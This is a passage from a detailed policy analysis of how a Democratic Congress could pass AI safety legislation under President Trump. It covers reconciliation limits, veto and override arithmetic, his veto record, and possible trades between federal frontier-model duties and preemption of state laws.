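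The incidental test excludes most regulation. In 2021, Democrats tried to raise the minimum wage to $15 through reconciliation. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the increase would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised that it broke the rule. An AI audit requirement would have a far smaller effect on the budget.

| Possible provision | Likely result under the Byrd rule |
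|---|---|
| Duty to hire an outside auditor or report incidents | Excluded, because it hardly affects the budget |
| Fines for breaking a safety duty | Excluded, because the revenue is incidental to the duty |
| Power to suspend a model | Excluded, because it is regulation |
| More money for the federal AI testing office | Allowed, if the committee's instructions cover it |
| Fee on data centres' electricity use | Probably allowed, if it is written mainly to raise revenue |
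| Grants for states on conditions related to AI | Possible, if the conditions apply closely to the new money |

In 2022, Democrats used reconciliation to charge oil and gas companies for excess methane emissions, so a fee can pass through reconciliation even when its supporters openly want to change behaviour. A fee on data centres could pay for grid improvements or help with household bills. A tax on developers that refuse an audit would be much riskier, because the Senate parliamentarian could easily see it as a safety rule written as a tax.

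Fifty-one senators could vote to disregard the parliamentarian's advice. But Democrats willing to do that could instead use the nuclear option on an ordinary AI bill, which would let them write the rules they want.

Trump would still have to sign a reconciliation bill. The procedure removes the need for four Republican votes in the Senate, but overriding a veto would still take two-thirds of each chamber. Bill Clinton vetoed a reconciliation bill from a Republican Congress in 1995 and Barack Obama vetoed another in 2016. Congress did not override either veto.

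## Signature, veto and override

Once the House and Senate pass identical text, the bill goes to Trump, who has ten days to respond. If he vetoes it, Democrats will need 11 Republican senators and 28 to 30 Republican representatives to override him, assuming every member votes. They are unlikely to find that many for a bill Trump strongly opposes, so most AI bills that get this far will depend on whether he is willing to sign.

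### The ten-day clock

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after Congress presents it to him, which can be days or even weeks after the final vote. If Congress presented an AI bill on Friday 12 March 2027, for example, Trump would have until midnight on Wednesday 24 March. *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (2019), by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service, describes the possible outcomes.

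| What the president does | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs the bill | It becomes law |
| Neither signs nor returns it while Congress is in session | It becomes law without a signature |
| Returns it to Congress with objections (a regular veto) | Congress can try to override |
| Does not sign it, and Congress's adjournment prevents its return (a pocket veto) | It dies, and Congress cannot override |

Presidents rarely let a bill become law without signing it, but doing so could suit Trump if he wanted to avoid both endorsing an AI bill and being blamed for killing a popular one.

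The risk of a pocket veto is greatest at the end of a Congress. Democrats would have to present a bill by Thursday 21 December 2028 to be sure that Trump's ten days end before this Congress does, and earlier if they wanted time to override a veto. During shorter breaks, Congress usually guards against a pocket veto by holding brief sessions and appointing an official to receive veto messages.

After a regular veto, the bill goes back to the chamber where it started, which for the FRONTIER Act would be the House. Members can vote on an override at once, postpone the vote, send the bill back to committee or set it aside, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Vetoes, 1789-Present*. They cannot amend the vetoed bill, so a compromise would require a new bill. The Senate votes on the override only if two-thirds of the House supports it first.

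Neither chamber has to schedule an override vote, and the Congressional Research Service (2014) notes that leaders often don't hold one when they lack the votes. Democratic leaders might still hold a losing vote on an AI bill. The Constitution requires a roll call on every override, so each House Republican would have to take a recorded position on AI safety before the 2028 election.

### Veto threats

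The White House usually warns Congress before a veto. Its budget office publishes a Statement of Administration Policy on many important bills, normally shortly before a floor vote. The Congressional Research Service (2016) distinguishes three kinds of veto threat in these statements: the president intends to veto the bill, agencies advise a veto, or senior advisers do. The first is the strongest. A threat in the name of advisers lets the president sign later without breaking his word.

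*Presidential Vetoes*, published by the House Clerk's office, notes that a veto threat can change a bill long before it reaches the president. If the president objected only to the power to pause AI models, for example, sponsors could drop that power and keep the audits and incident reports.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act reached the House floor in 2026, so the White House statement to watch for is one issued before a floor vote in 2027. It would be better evidence than a general remark about AI or vetoes because it would respond to a specific text. However, Trump also makes veto threats himself, and his staff's wording does not bind him.

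### How many Republicans an override needs

An override requires two-thirds of the members present and voting in each chamber, provided a quorum is present, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). If everyone votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators.

Democrats will have 260 to 262 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Under the lower counts that WilmerHale used in November, they would have needed 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override a veto.

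Absences reduce the total from which the two-thirds is calculated. Democrats need two fewer Republican votes for every three Republicans who stay away, and one more for every three Democrats who do. A Democrat who votes no hurts the chance of an override more than one who stays away, since each no vote has to be offset by another Republican vote.

| Situation | House Republicans needed | Senate Republicans needed |
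|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes and all Democrats vote yes | 28–30 | 11 |
| 15 House Republicans and 3 Senate Republicans are absent | 18–20 | 9 |
| 15 House Democrats and 3 Senate Democrats are absent | 33–35 | 12 |
| 15 House Democrats and 3 Senate Democrats vote no | 43–45 | 14 |

Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split among Democrats, so some could well defect. A bill mild enough to attract 30 House Republicans might lose some progressives, especially if it displaced state laws. Still, many Democrats who disliked such a bill would probably vote to override, because voting to sustain the veto would mean siding with Trump.

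An override looks harder in the Senate, where Democrats need one in four Republicans, than in the House, where they need about one in six. Even if Hawley, Kennedy, Grassley and Britt, who have all sponsored AI rules of some kind, voted to override, seven more Republican senators would have to join them. Ending a filibuster takes only four Republicans, while an override would require eleven to vote directly against a decision Trump had already made.

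### The record of vetoes and overrides

Congress rarely overrides vetoes. The Congressional Research Service counted 2,576 vetoes from 1789 to July 2019. Of these, 1,510 were regular vetoes, and Congress overrode 111 of them, or 7.4%. It has overridden one more since then, for a total of 112. The U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump* put the number of vetoes at 2,597 before the first of his second term, and his two vetoes in December 2025 raised it to 2,599.

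The historical percentage understates how often modern Congresses override vetoes, because presidents before 1961 vetoed many bills. A better comparison may be 1975 and 1976, after the Democrats' landslide following the Watergate scandal. They began that Congress with 291 House seats, enough to override a veto in the House without Republican votes if all Democrats voted together. Congress overrode only 8 of the 32 regular vetoes in those two years, although the House made 17 attempts, according to the think tank Brookings (2024). The party then included many conservative southerners and was less united than it is now, but today's Democrats have about 30 fewer House seats.

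Trump issued no vetoes in 2017 and 2018, when Republicans controlled both chambers. He issued ten in the rest of his first term, after Democrats took the House, and Congress overrode one, according to Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump*. By April 2026, Ballotpedia had counted two vetoes in his second term.

| Date of veto | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Resolution to end the emergency at the Mexican border | House override failed |
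| April 2019 | Resolution to end American support for the war in Yemen | Senate override failed |
| July 2019 | Three resolutions to block arms sales, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Senate overrides failed |
| October 2019 | Second resolution to end the border emergency | Senate override failed |
| May 2020 | Resolution to limit military action against Iran | Senate override failed |
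| May 2020 | Resolution to cancel a rule on student loan relief | House override failed |
| December 2020 | Annual defence bill | Congress overrode the veto |
| January 2021 | Bill to phase out large fishing driftnets | Congress ended without a vote |
| December 2025 | Bill to ease repayments for a Colorado water pipeline (H.R. 131) | House override failed, 248–177 |
| December 2025 | Bill to help a Florida tribe protect a village from flooding (H.R. 504) | House override failed, 236–188 |

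Eight of these twelve measures were resolutions to undo or limit actions by Trump's administration. The other four were ordinary bills, all with support from both parties, so bipartisan support has been poor protection against a Trump veto.

#### The two vetoes of December 2025

Trump said he vetoed the Colorado bill because of its cost. The bill would have stretched local repayments over 75 years and halved the interest rate on a $1.3 billion project. However, Crerar (2025), in *Trump issues first veto of second term, blocks Colorado water pipeline*, noted that Trump had promised to retaliate against Colorado for imprisoning Tina Peters, a former county clerk whom the state convicted of crimes connected to election equipment. Trump made clear that he vetoed the Florida bill to punish the tribe for joining a lawsuit against his immigration policy, according to Axios' *Trump's first vetoes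 of second term reject bipartisan bills* (2025).

E&E News' *Will Congress override Trump's vetoes?* reported that an override looked possible because neither bill had faced any opposition in Congress. When the House voted on 8 January 2026, 35 Republicans voted to override the veto of the Colorado bill, which Republican Lauren Boebert had sponsored, but only 24 voted to override the veto of the Florida bill. About 180 House Republicans upheld vetoes of bills that none of them had opposed a few weeks earlier.

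Thirty-five Republican votes would be enough to override a veto in the new House, but 24 would not. There will also be fewer Republicans, however. The 35 were about one in six of the Republicans who voted, almost exactly the share that Democrats will need in 2027. Republicans may defy Trump more readily after their defeat, but losing on a frontier AI bill would matter much more to him than losing on a water pipeline. A large Republican vote for an AI bill at first passage would be encouraging but would not guarantee an override.

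### The defence bill override of 2020–2021

The one veto that Congress overrode is especially relevant because it involved a must-pass bill and a dispute over technology law. In December 2020 Trump wanted the defence bill to repeal Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. He also objected to provisions to rename military bases that honoured Confederate officers and to limit troop withdrawals. Congress passed the bill without the repeal, by 335 to 78 in the House and 84 to 13 in the Senate.

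Trump vetoed the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2021 on 23 December 2020, the last of the ten days he had to act on it. The House voted to override on 28 December by 322 to 87, well above the 273 votes needed for a two-thirds majority. The Senate followed on 1 January 2021, by 81 to 13. Without that vote, the bill would have died when that Congress ended two days later.

Republicans had several reasons to break with Trump. Congress had passed a defence bill every year for 59 years, and this one included a pay rise for troops. The Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, James Inhofe, said Section 230 had nothing to do with the military. Trump had also lost the election and would leave office within three weeks of the Senate vote. Even so, Republican support in the House fell from 140 votes at passage to 109 on the override, because some who supported the bill would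 not vote to overrule him.

That number is more than three times what Democrats need in 2027, which supports the idea of attaching AI rules to a defence bill. But in 2020 Trump was the one holding up military legislation over an unrelated technology measure, whereas in 2027 he could accuse Democrats of doing so and offer to sign the same defence bill without its AI rules. Republicans could then support both the troops and the president by upholding the veto and voting for a clean bill. An AI measure with a clear military purpose, such as security testing of models that the Pentagon buys, would be harder to attack this way.

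Republicans also had less to fear from a president who was about to leave office. In December 2027, however, Trump will have more than a year left in his term, and his endorsements could still matter in the 2028 primaries.

Hawley and Kennedy, two of the Republican senators most likely to support AI rules, both voted to uphold the veto. This is weak evidence of how they would vote on AI, since Hawley shared Trump's wish to change Section 230. Six members of the Democratic caucus also voted to uphold it, including Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden. Sanders and Warren have often opposed defence bills because of their cost, so Democrats should not expect all 56 of their senators to support a defence package just because it contains AI rules.

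### The "Mr. Veto" promise

In an interview released by the podcast *Pod Force One* on 2 November 2026, the day before the election, Trump said that if Republicans lost Congress, "I guess I'll become Mr. Veto." He also said he would "veto everything", according to Tom Sanders's Newsweek article *Trump says he'll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats win midterms* (2026).

Trump's veto promise covered any bill Democrats sent him and did not single out AI. He expected to veto bills for "a month or two", after which Democrats would "come over, and you make a deal". He was describing a way to begin negotiations rather than a plan to reject all legislation until 2029.

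A simple AI bill on incident reporting might reach Trump early in 2027, while he still wanted to show that he would use the veto. A version of the FRONTIER Act attached to the defence bill would arrive in December, long after the one or two months he described. His estimate was casual and should not be given much weight, but a veto of the first bill would not rule out his signing the second.

He has continued to send both messages since then:

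- On election day he told CBS News, in *Trump says he is prepared to use "tremendous powers" if Democrats take control* (2026), "I have the ultimate power — it's called 'veto.'" He told Politico the same day that he would work with Democrats and did not want to spend two years vetoing everything, according to Open Magazine's *Trump declares himself ‘Mr. Veto’* (2026).
- After the results, he congratulated the Democrats and said he looked forward to working with them, as Open Magazine's *Trump’s ‘VETO’ warning* (2026) reported. Within days he had also posted a portrait of himself with the words "MR. VETO".
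- On 26 November, Thanksgiving, he posted an AI-generated picture of himself with a large veto stamp and the caption "Veto Corleone", a pun on the mafia boss in *The Godfather*. Palmer (2026), in *Lame Duck Trump, 80, Indulges in Weird Mafia Boss Fantasy*, adds that his online shop sells a "Veto" hat. Reed (2026), in *Trump dubs himself ‘Veto Corleone’ as Democrats prepare to take power*, still thought Trump was signalling some willingness to cooperate.

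None of these remarks shows whether he would veto an AI bill, and his record after Democrats won the House in 2018 is not much clearer. Shortly before that election, in October, he said "we will certainly try" when asked about working with Democrats, according to The American Presidency Project's *Interview with Jonathan Karl of ABC News* (2018). Over the next two years he issued all ten of his first-term vetoes, but he also signed pandemic relief and the law implementing a new trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

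Other presidents have signed revised versions of bills they first vetoed. Bill Clinton vetoed two versions of welfare reform from a Republican Congress, then signed a third in 1996. Democrats who want an AI law may likewise have to revise their bill after a first veto to address Trump's objections.

### Why Trump might sign

Hashim gives the most optimistic case. He expects Trump, who hates losing, to question the advisers who steered him before the election. He also expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation, because they want to avoid upsetting Congress and must prepare for a possible Democratic president after 2028. With public concern about AI still rising, Trump could then sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier.

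Hashim's point about the companies is more convincing, since they have already accepted similar duties under the Super Intelligence accord. Trump would find it easier to sign a bill if the executives who stood beside him in September asked him to. Trump's reaction to the defeat is harder to predict. Hashim was writing the morning after the election, and a president who has lost Congress could just as easily become more combative.

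AI is also one of the few subjects on which both parties want legislation, so Giella thinks Trump may have to reconsider his veto strategy. Giella quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that 81% of voters in its pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. The figure probably exaggerates the pressure on Trump, because almost anyone can support "AI safety" in general. It does not show that voters want a particular bill or would punish him for vetoing it.

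A very large majority in Congress might persuade him more effectively. In 2017 Trump signed sanctions on Russia that he called "seriously flawed", after the House had passed them by 419 to 3 and the Senate by 98 to 2. In November 2025 he signed a law ordering the release of government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He had resisted the release for months, but changed his position shortly before the House passed the bill by 427 to 1. Both bills were prominent and Congress would almost certainly have overridden a veto, so a veto would have brought him a public defeat without stopping either bill.

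Democrats might not need margins quite that wide. If 50 House Republicans and 15 Republican senators voted for an AI bill, Trump would have to consider whether enough of them would vote to override a veto. This is another reason for Democrats to seek more Republican votes than they need for passage.

### Why Trump might veto

The most obvious reason to doubt that Trump would sign a bill is that he has opposed binding AI rules throughout his second term, mainly because he thinks they would help China catch up. He can also argue that the accord makes a law unnecessary, and he will have new evidence for this just as Congress begins work if the companies meet their deadlines in December and January. His argument will be much weaker if a company misses a deadline or an auditor finds something alarming.

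Trump may also feel little need to bargain. Tom Sanders cites a Reuters report that White House officials spent months before the election planning how to advance the president's agenda without Congress, by identifying what he could legally do alone and where he could test the limits of his authority. Trump would still need Congress to fund the government and confirm nominees, so it will have some leverage. But the plan leaves him fewer reasons to accept an AI law in exchange for something else he wants from Congress.

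Personal conflicts could also decide whether Trump vetoes a bill. *Trump issues the first vetoes of his term* (Price and Kinnard, 2025) observed that the December 2025 vetoes had the effect of punishing supporters of the bills who had opposed him on other issues. An AI bill would be at greater risk of a veto if its best-known sponsor had investigated Trump's family or voted to impeach him. Democrats could reduce this risk by letting a Republican such as Obernolte take much of the credit, though that may be difficult for members who campaigned on standing up to Trump.

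Trump could also object to the FRONTIER Act's limit on the president's emergency powers over AI models, even if he accepted every safety duty in the bill. Most of his vetoes have protected his administration's freedom to act on the border, arms sales or Iran. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem because it adds to the government's powers without restricting the ones he already uses.

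## Terms on which Trump and the Democrats could agree

In the largest deal available, Trump would accept federal safety duties on frontier developers and Democrats would accept limits on state AI laws. This would be hard for Democrats because they would give up state laws already in force in exchange for duties that Trump's own agencies would have to enforce. Smaller deals on electricity costs, cybersecurity or incident reports mostly avoid that problem and look easier to reach.

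### What each side wants

The White House set out its requests on 20 March 2026 in the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The framework is a list of recommendations, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) that it lacks detail on how to turn them into legislation. David Sacks calls the priorities the "5 Cs": child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. The framework also calls for limits on state law.

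| Subject | What the White House wants Congress to do | What it wants Congress to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Require age checks, parental controls and features that reduce sexual exploitation and self-harm | Vague content standards and open-ended liability |
| Communities | Protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres; speed up federal permits; fight AI scams | – |
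| Creators | Consider protecting people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI copies | Anything that affects how courts rule on training AI with copyrighted work |
| Censorship | Stop the government from pressing AI providers to change content for partisan reasons | – |
| Competitiveness | Set up test programmes with lighter rules; open federal data to developers | A new federal body that writes AI rules |
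| State laws | Preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | Preempting general laws, zoning or a state's own use of AI |

Very little of this concerns frontier safety. The White House wants national security agencies to understand what frontier models can do and to plan for the dangers, but it does not ask for audits, published safety plans or incident reports. The censorship request responds to conservative complaints of bias by technology companies, which the companies deny, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026). But as written, it restrains the government, not the companies, so Democrats who dislike how this administration treats AI companies could support it too.

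Democrats complained that the White House had left out labour, education, privacy, transparency, content authenticity, ways for consumers to seek redress and a serious role for states, according to *The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). They also wanted civil rights, energy and data centres in any talks. Some of these complaints are that the White House's proposals are too weak. The White House does mention workforce training and electricity bills, for example, but wants Congress to support training through "non-regulatory methods".

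The March document may understate what the administration would accept. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked shift among senior officials after that, with some even considering a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Trump then chose a voluntary accord in September, so the shift has not yet produced support for a law. Senate Republicans may be more willing to legislate. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that their leader, John Thune, said "Guardrails there make sense to me" when asked that month about rules for frontier models. It contrasts this with the position of Trump, who saw no such role for Congress.

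### Federal safety rules in return for limits on state laws

Democrats could win stronger rules from this trade than state laws provide. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, but Bullock points out that its law gives officials no explicit power to write detailed rules. Because each company pays its own auditor, auditors may compete to be lenient. In California, according to Bullock, xAI meets the transparency law with a bare-bones safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both audits and safety frameworks. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, add that AI's central role in national security and foreign relations is a reason for Congress, rather than the states, to take control of it.

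#### Which state laws would go

The effect on the states depends heavily on the wording. The table compares the FRONTIER Act as introduced with the broader June draft that preceded it and with the White House's request. The entries for the White House are less certain because it has not published a legal text.

| State or local law | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | White House request |
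|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Displaces for three years | Displaces permanently, if courts follow the sponsors' intent | Displaces |
| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Displaces for three years | Probably leaves in force | Probably displaces |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly displaces for three years | Leaves in force | Unclear |
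| Idaho's law on chatbots and children | May displace for three years | Leaves in force | Unclear |
| Local zoning rules for data centres | Leaves in force | Leaves in force | Leaves in force |

The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does rather than its title. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from doing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a company could obey only by retraining its model might count as regulating development.

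*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a much narrower clause, which would override state laws only on outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the clause applies to existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. California's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies would probably survive because they fall outside these three areas.

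This comes close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules only where it puts similar federal rules in their place. Bullock thought that most AI safety groups would support that or at least stay neutral. However, the bill misses one-to-one preemption in three places:

- Small developers. Those with little revenue would not need an auditor under federal law, and no state could require one.
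- Smaller models. The federal duty to report incidents covers frontier models, while the clause stops states from requiring incident reports about any AI model, apart from rules to protect children.
- Timing. The clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, about a year before the federal duties on safety frameworks and audits. California could not enforce its own framework rule in the meantime.

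The sponsors could fix all three by letting states keep any duty until a matching federal one applies to the same developer and model. The largest companies would still get a single federal standard, so they would have little reason to object.

#### How long the limits would last

The June draft's federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, as DLA Piper notes, and so would its preemption of state laws. Congress would then have had to renegotiate the bargain, or states would have regained their powers. The FRONTIER Act has no end date for either the duties or the preemption.

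Democrats would benefit from permanent federal duties, but accepting permanent preemption would be a serious concession. Bullock warned that a federal law could lock in the standards of 2026, because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A reasonable compromise would make the duties permanent and let the preemption expire after three to five years. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the next president and a new Congress would decide whether to extend the preemption. Companies would get less certainty, but they would have an incentive to support updates to the federal rules.

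#### Who gains from a narrower or broader clause

The narrowest option is a federal floor, under which every developer must meet the federal standard and states can add stricter rules. States and safety groups would gain the most. Companies would gain almost nothing, since they would still have to follow each state's law, and Trump would lose his main reason to sign.

The White House's version would help far more companies. It would end state regulation of AI development and stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. It would also protect people's use of AI for anything they could lawfully do without it. This protection could reach well beyond frontier safety, perhaps into state rules on hiring or lending.

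Democrats would want much stronger federal rules in exchange for that, and they might still refuse. Labour unions and consumer advocates attacked even the June draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling, Roll Call reported. His group also bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose limits on state laws. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, proposed a more useful test, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The FRONTIER Act roughly passes that test on catastrophic risk, apart from the gaps above, but the White House's version does not.

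Democrats have the stronger position on this question because state laws stay in force if talks fail, and more are probably coming. Trahan expects California to start certifying independent evaluators soon and writes that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. Each new state law makes a federal standard more valuable to the companies. The Justice Department's lawsuits against states could weaken the Democrats' position, but each suit challenges only one law and may fail. Democrats can therefore insist on a narrow clause.

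They should also read the enforcement provisions closely. The FRONTIER Act lets participating state attorneys general sue over violations of the federal duties, but a state's case has to wait if the US Attorney General sues over the same violations. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could sue, settle for a small fine and leave the state with nothing to pursue. The right to sue is therefore weaker compensation for states losing their own laws than it looks.

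### Smaller agreements

A smaller deal could build on the 11 AI bills that House committees approved in the summer of 2026, though none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump and the Democrats seem to have some overlap on six subjects.

| Subject | Republican support | White House position | Companies' position | Main Democratic objection |
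|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | A weak bill came close to passing in September 2026 | Wants Congress to protect households | Large firms have signed a pledge | The White House also wants faster permits |
| Cybersecurity | Obernolte, Houchin and Franklin | Ordered security work on advanced models in June | Benefit from legal protection | Does little about frontier safety |
| Incident reports | Moran, Obernolte, Houchin and Franklin | No request to Congress in March | Already have state reporting duties | Limits on how officials can use reports |
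| Shutdown mechanisms | Moran and Kennedy | No request to Congress in March | Six firms promised internal controls | Power for Trump's officials over companies |
| Children's safety | Britt, Hawley and House committee Republicans | Detailed requests | Accept some age checks, resist liability | Federal rules could be weaker than state ones |
| Chip-export security | Tom Cotton of Arkansas and others | Wants stricter enforcement but allows some sales to China | Nvidia opposes mandatory controls in chips | Leaves approved sales alone |

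Electricity costs look like the easiest subject to agree on. Major technology firms agreed to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, according to *White House Unveils AI Policy Framework With Legislative Proposals*, and the White House wants Congress to act in line with it. Schumer has also named electricity costs as a priority. The White House also wants to make it easier for developers to build their own power plants beside data centres. Many of these plants would probably burn gas, so environmentalists would object, as would members of Congress who want a moratorium on new data centres. A compromise could require data centres to pay their full grid costs and speed up permits only for those that do. This would help households without making AI models safer.

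Cybersecurity is almost as promising. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability. The June draft would have extended it through fiscal 2035. Roll Call attributed the delay in a long-term renewal partly to political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency, which a new bill's supporters would have to overcome again. In return, Democrats could ask for something more lasting, such as a permanent legal basis for CAISSI. The June draft would have given the office $100 million a year, according to Bullock. It would also have let the office write rules, so the White House might see the office as the new regulator it told Congress not to create. A testing office without that power would fit the White House's request for more technical expertise in government.

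Incident reporting is the most valuable of the small measures for frontier safety. The largest developers already have to report serious incidents to California, so a confidential federal report would add little work. Republicans can defend it as a narrow rule. Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act for covering only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But Moran's separate reporting bill had no cosponsors in July, which suggests that few Republicans considered it urgent. Democrats are likely to resist the bill's ban on using reports to regulate a company. The two sides could compromise by protecting companies that report promptly but not those that conceal an incident.

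Shutdown mechanisms have conservative sponsors and are easy to explain to voters. The hard question is whether the company orders the shutdown, as Kennedy proposes, or the government does, as Lieu and Moran prefer. Some Democrats may hesitate to give this administration that power after its dispute with Anthropic. Both parties could accept a law that required companies to build and test the mechanism and let a court quickly review any government order to use it. Developers that publish their models' weights would have the most reason to oppose it.

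Children's safety has the broadest public appeal but a long record of failed negotiations. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a package on children and teenagers online in March 2026, and the White House made more requests on this subject than on most others. The parties disagree about lawsuits and state law. The White House warns against open-ended liability, while the AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue developers over defective products. Steinhauser argues that states have already done far more for children than the June draft would have. A bill could require parental controls and safeguards against self-harm while leaving existing liability and state laws alone. Companies would complain that laws still differed between states, but few would want to campaign against child protection.

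Trump and many Democrats share the goal of chip-export security, but he could still veto a bill on it. In 2025 Cotton introduced a bill to require a way to check the location of advanced chips after export, and the administration's Action Plan recommended exploring such checks. Nvidia has warned that mandatory controls inside chips could create security weaknesses. Many Democrats would support action against smuggling but would also want to stop the H200 sales that Trump approved, which he would almost certainly resist. An agreement would therefore have to cover smuggling alone, leaving a large legal route for chips to reach China.

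If even these talks stall, the parties could create a commission. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission with public and private members, citing those that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Paul's offer of a study committee suggests that even a sceptical Republican could accept one. Baird also favours requiring some safeguards right away, including independent reviewers embedded in AI companies, so that a commission does not delay everything else. A bill that only created a commission would be easy for Trump to sign, mainly because it would require nothing of the companies for a year or more.

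### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act combines preemption with more regulation than many Democratic bills. It would write Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws into statute and build a large federal system around it. Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, list its main requirements:

- Developers would have a duty to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users, under rules from the Federal Trade Commission.
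- Frontier developers would need plans for catastrophic risk, would report regularly to the Homeland Security Department and would take part in an evaluation programme run by the Energy Department.
- The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue over defective AI systems.
- Online platforms would have to take reasonable care to protect users under 17.
- People could sue companies that trained AI on their personal or copyrighted data without explicit consent.
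- High-risk systems would need regular tests for bias, including bias based on political affiliation.

In return, the bill would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and most state laws on digital replicas of people, but preserve generally applicable law. Its preemption of frontier safety laws is therefore fairly close to the FRONTIER Act's.

The bill is useful evidence that a conservative senator can present strict AI rules as part of Trump's programme, but weaker evidence that Trump would sign them. The White House's March requests conflict with the bill on liability and leave the copyright question about training data to the courts. Loring and Ryan, lawyers at Jones Walker, also see a gap between Trump's promise of a "minimally burdensome" standard and the many duties in Blackburn's text. They reported opposition from the technology industry and from progressive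 groups that disliked the preemption. Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill when they wrote in January 2026.

Democrats could borrow parts of the AI bill named after Trump in 2027. Its evaluation programme resembles the one that Hawley and Blumenthal support, and Republicans would find it awkward to call an idea from a bill with Trump's name on it an attack on innovation. Copying the whole bill would be a mistake, because its copyright and platform rules would attract opponents who do not object to frontier safety measures.

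### The case for light-touch rules

Londono, of the Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) that the veto helps show what kind of law is possible. He notes that many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but their bills have to survive a president who prefers a light touch. He sees this as an opportunity to address the main concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation.

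The political part of this argument is convincing because Democrats cannot count on overriding a veto. Rules on transparency and incident reports are much more likely to become law than a requirement for federal approval of every new model. But a bill that Trump would accept could still be too weak to address serious risks.

Londono's position on state law makes a deal harder. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a response to Senator Cantwell's frontier AI framework, he says a federal law has to be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Light federal rules with broad preemption would leave Democrats with less regulation than they have now, so they would do better to pass nothing and keep the state laws. If Trump insists on light federal duties, he can reasonably expect only narrow preemption.

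### Why talks could fail

Democrats may decide to wait for a new president in January 2029. In March 2026 Lieu argued for delaying a deal until after the midterms, when Democrats could expect more leverage. They now have it, and some members will apply the same reasoning to the next presidential election. They lose less by waiting while state laws remain in force. Trahan rejects this approach, arguing that the risks "are not waiting for the next election" and that the next president will inherit whatever Congress builds before then. Trahan seems right about the risks, given how quickly AI systems improved in 2026. Democrats also cannot be sure of winning the presidency or keeping both chambers.

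Progressives may refuse to limit state laws at all. If 100 House Democrats voted against a compromise, the other 160 would need 58 Republicans to pass it. If 60 voted no, the rest would need only 18. A bill that Trump supports could win that many Republicans, but Democratic leaders rarely want to pass a major bill that so many of their own members oppose. They could offer progressives a vote on another measure, such as protection from electricity costs, but they could not promise that Trump would sign it.

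Trump may prefer voluntary commitments because he can take credit for them without sharing it and revise them without asking Congress. But neither a company's promise nor his executive order can displace a state law. If he still wants one national standard, he needs Congress, which is probably the best reason to think he will negotiate.

Distrust could still prevent a deal that both sides would otherwise accept. A preemption clause needs little government action to take effect, because companies can cite it in court as soon as a state tries to apply its law. The federal safety duties depend on officials to write rules, license evaluators and bring cases. Democrats could therefore give up state laws at once and wait years for a federal replacement. They can reduce that risk by making preemption lapse if the Commerce Department misses its deadlines. Trump's response to that condition would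 be good evidence of whether he wants a national standard or only an end to state rules.

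## How federal agencies could resist a new law, and how Congress could respond

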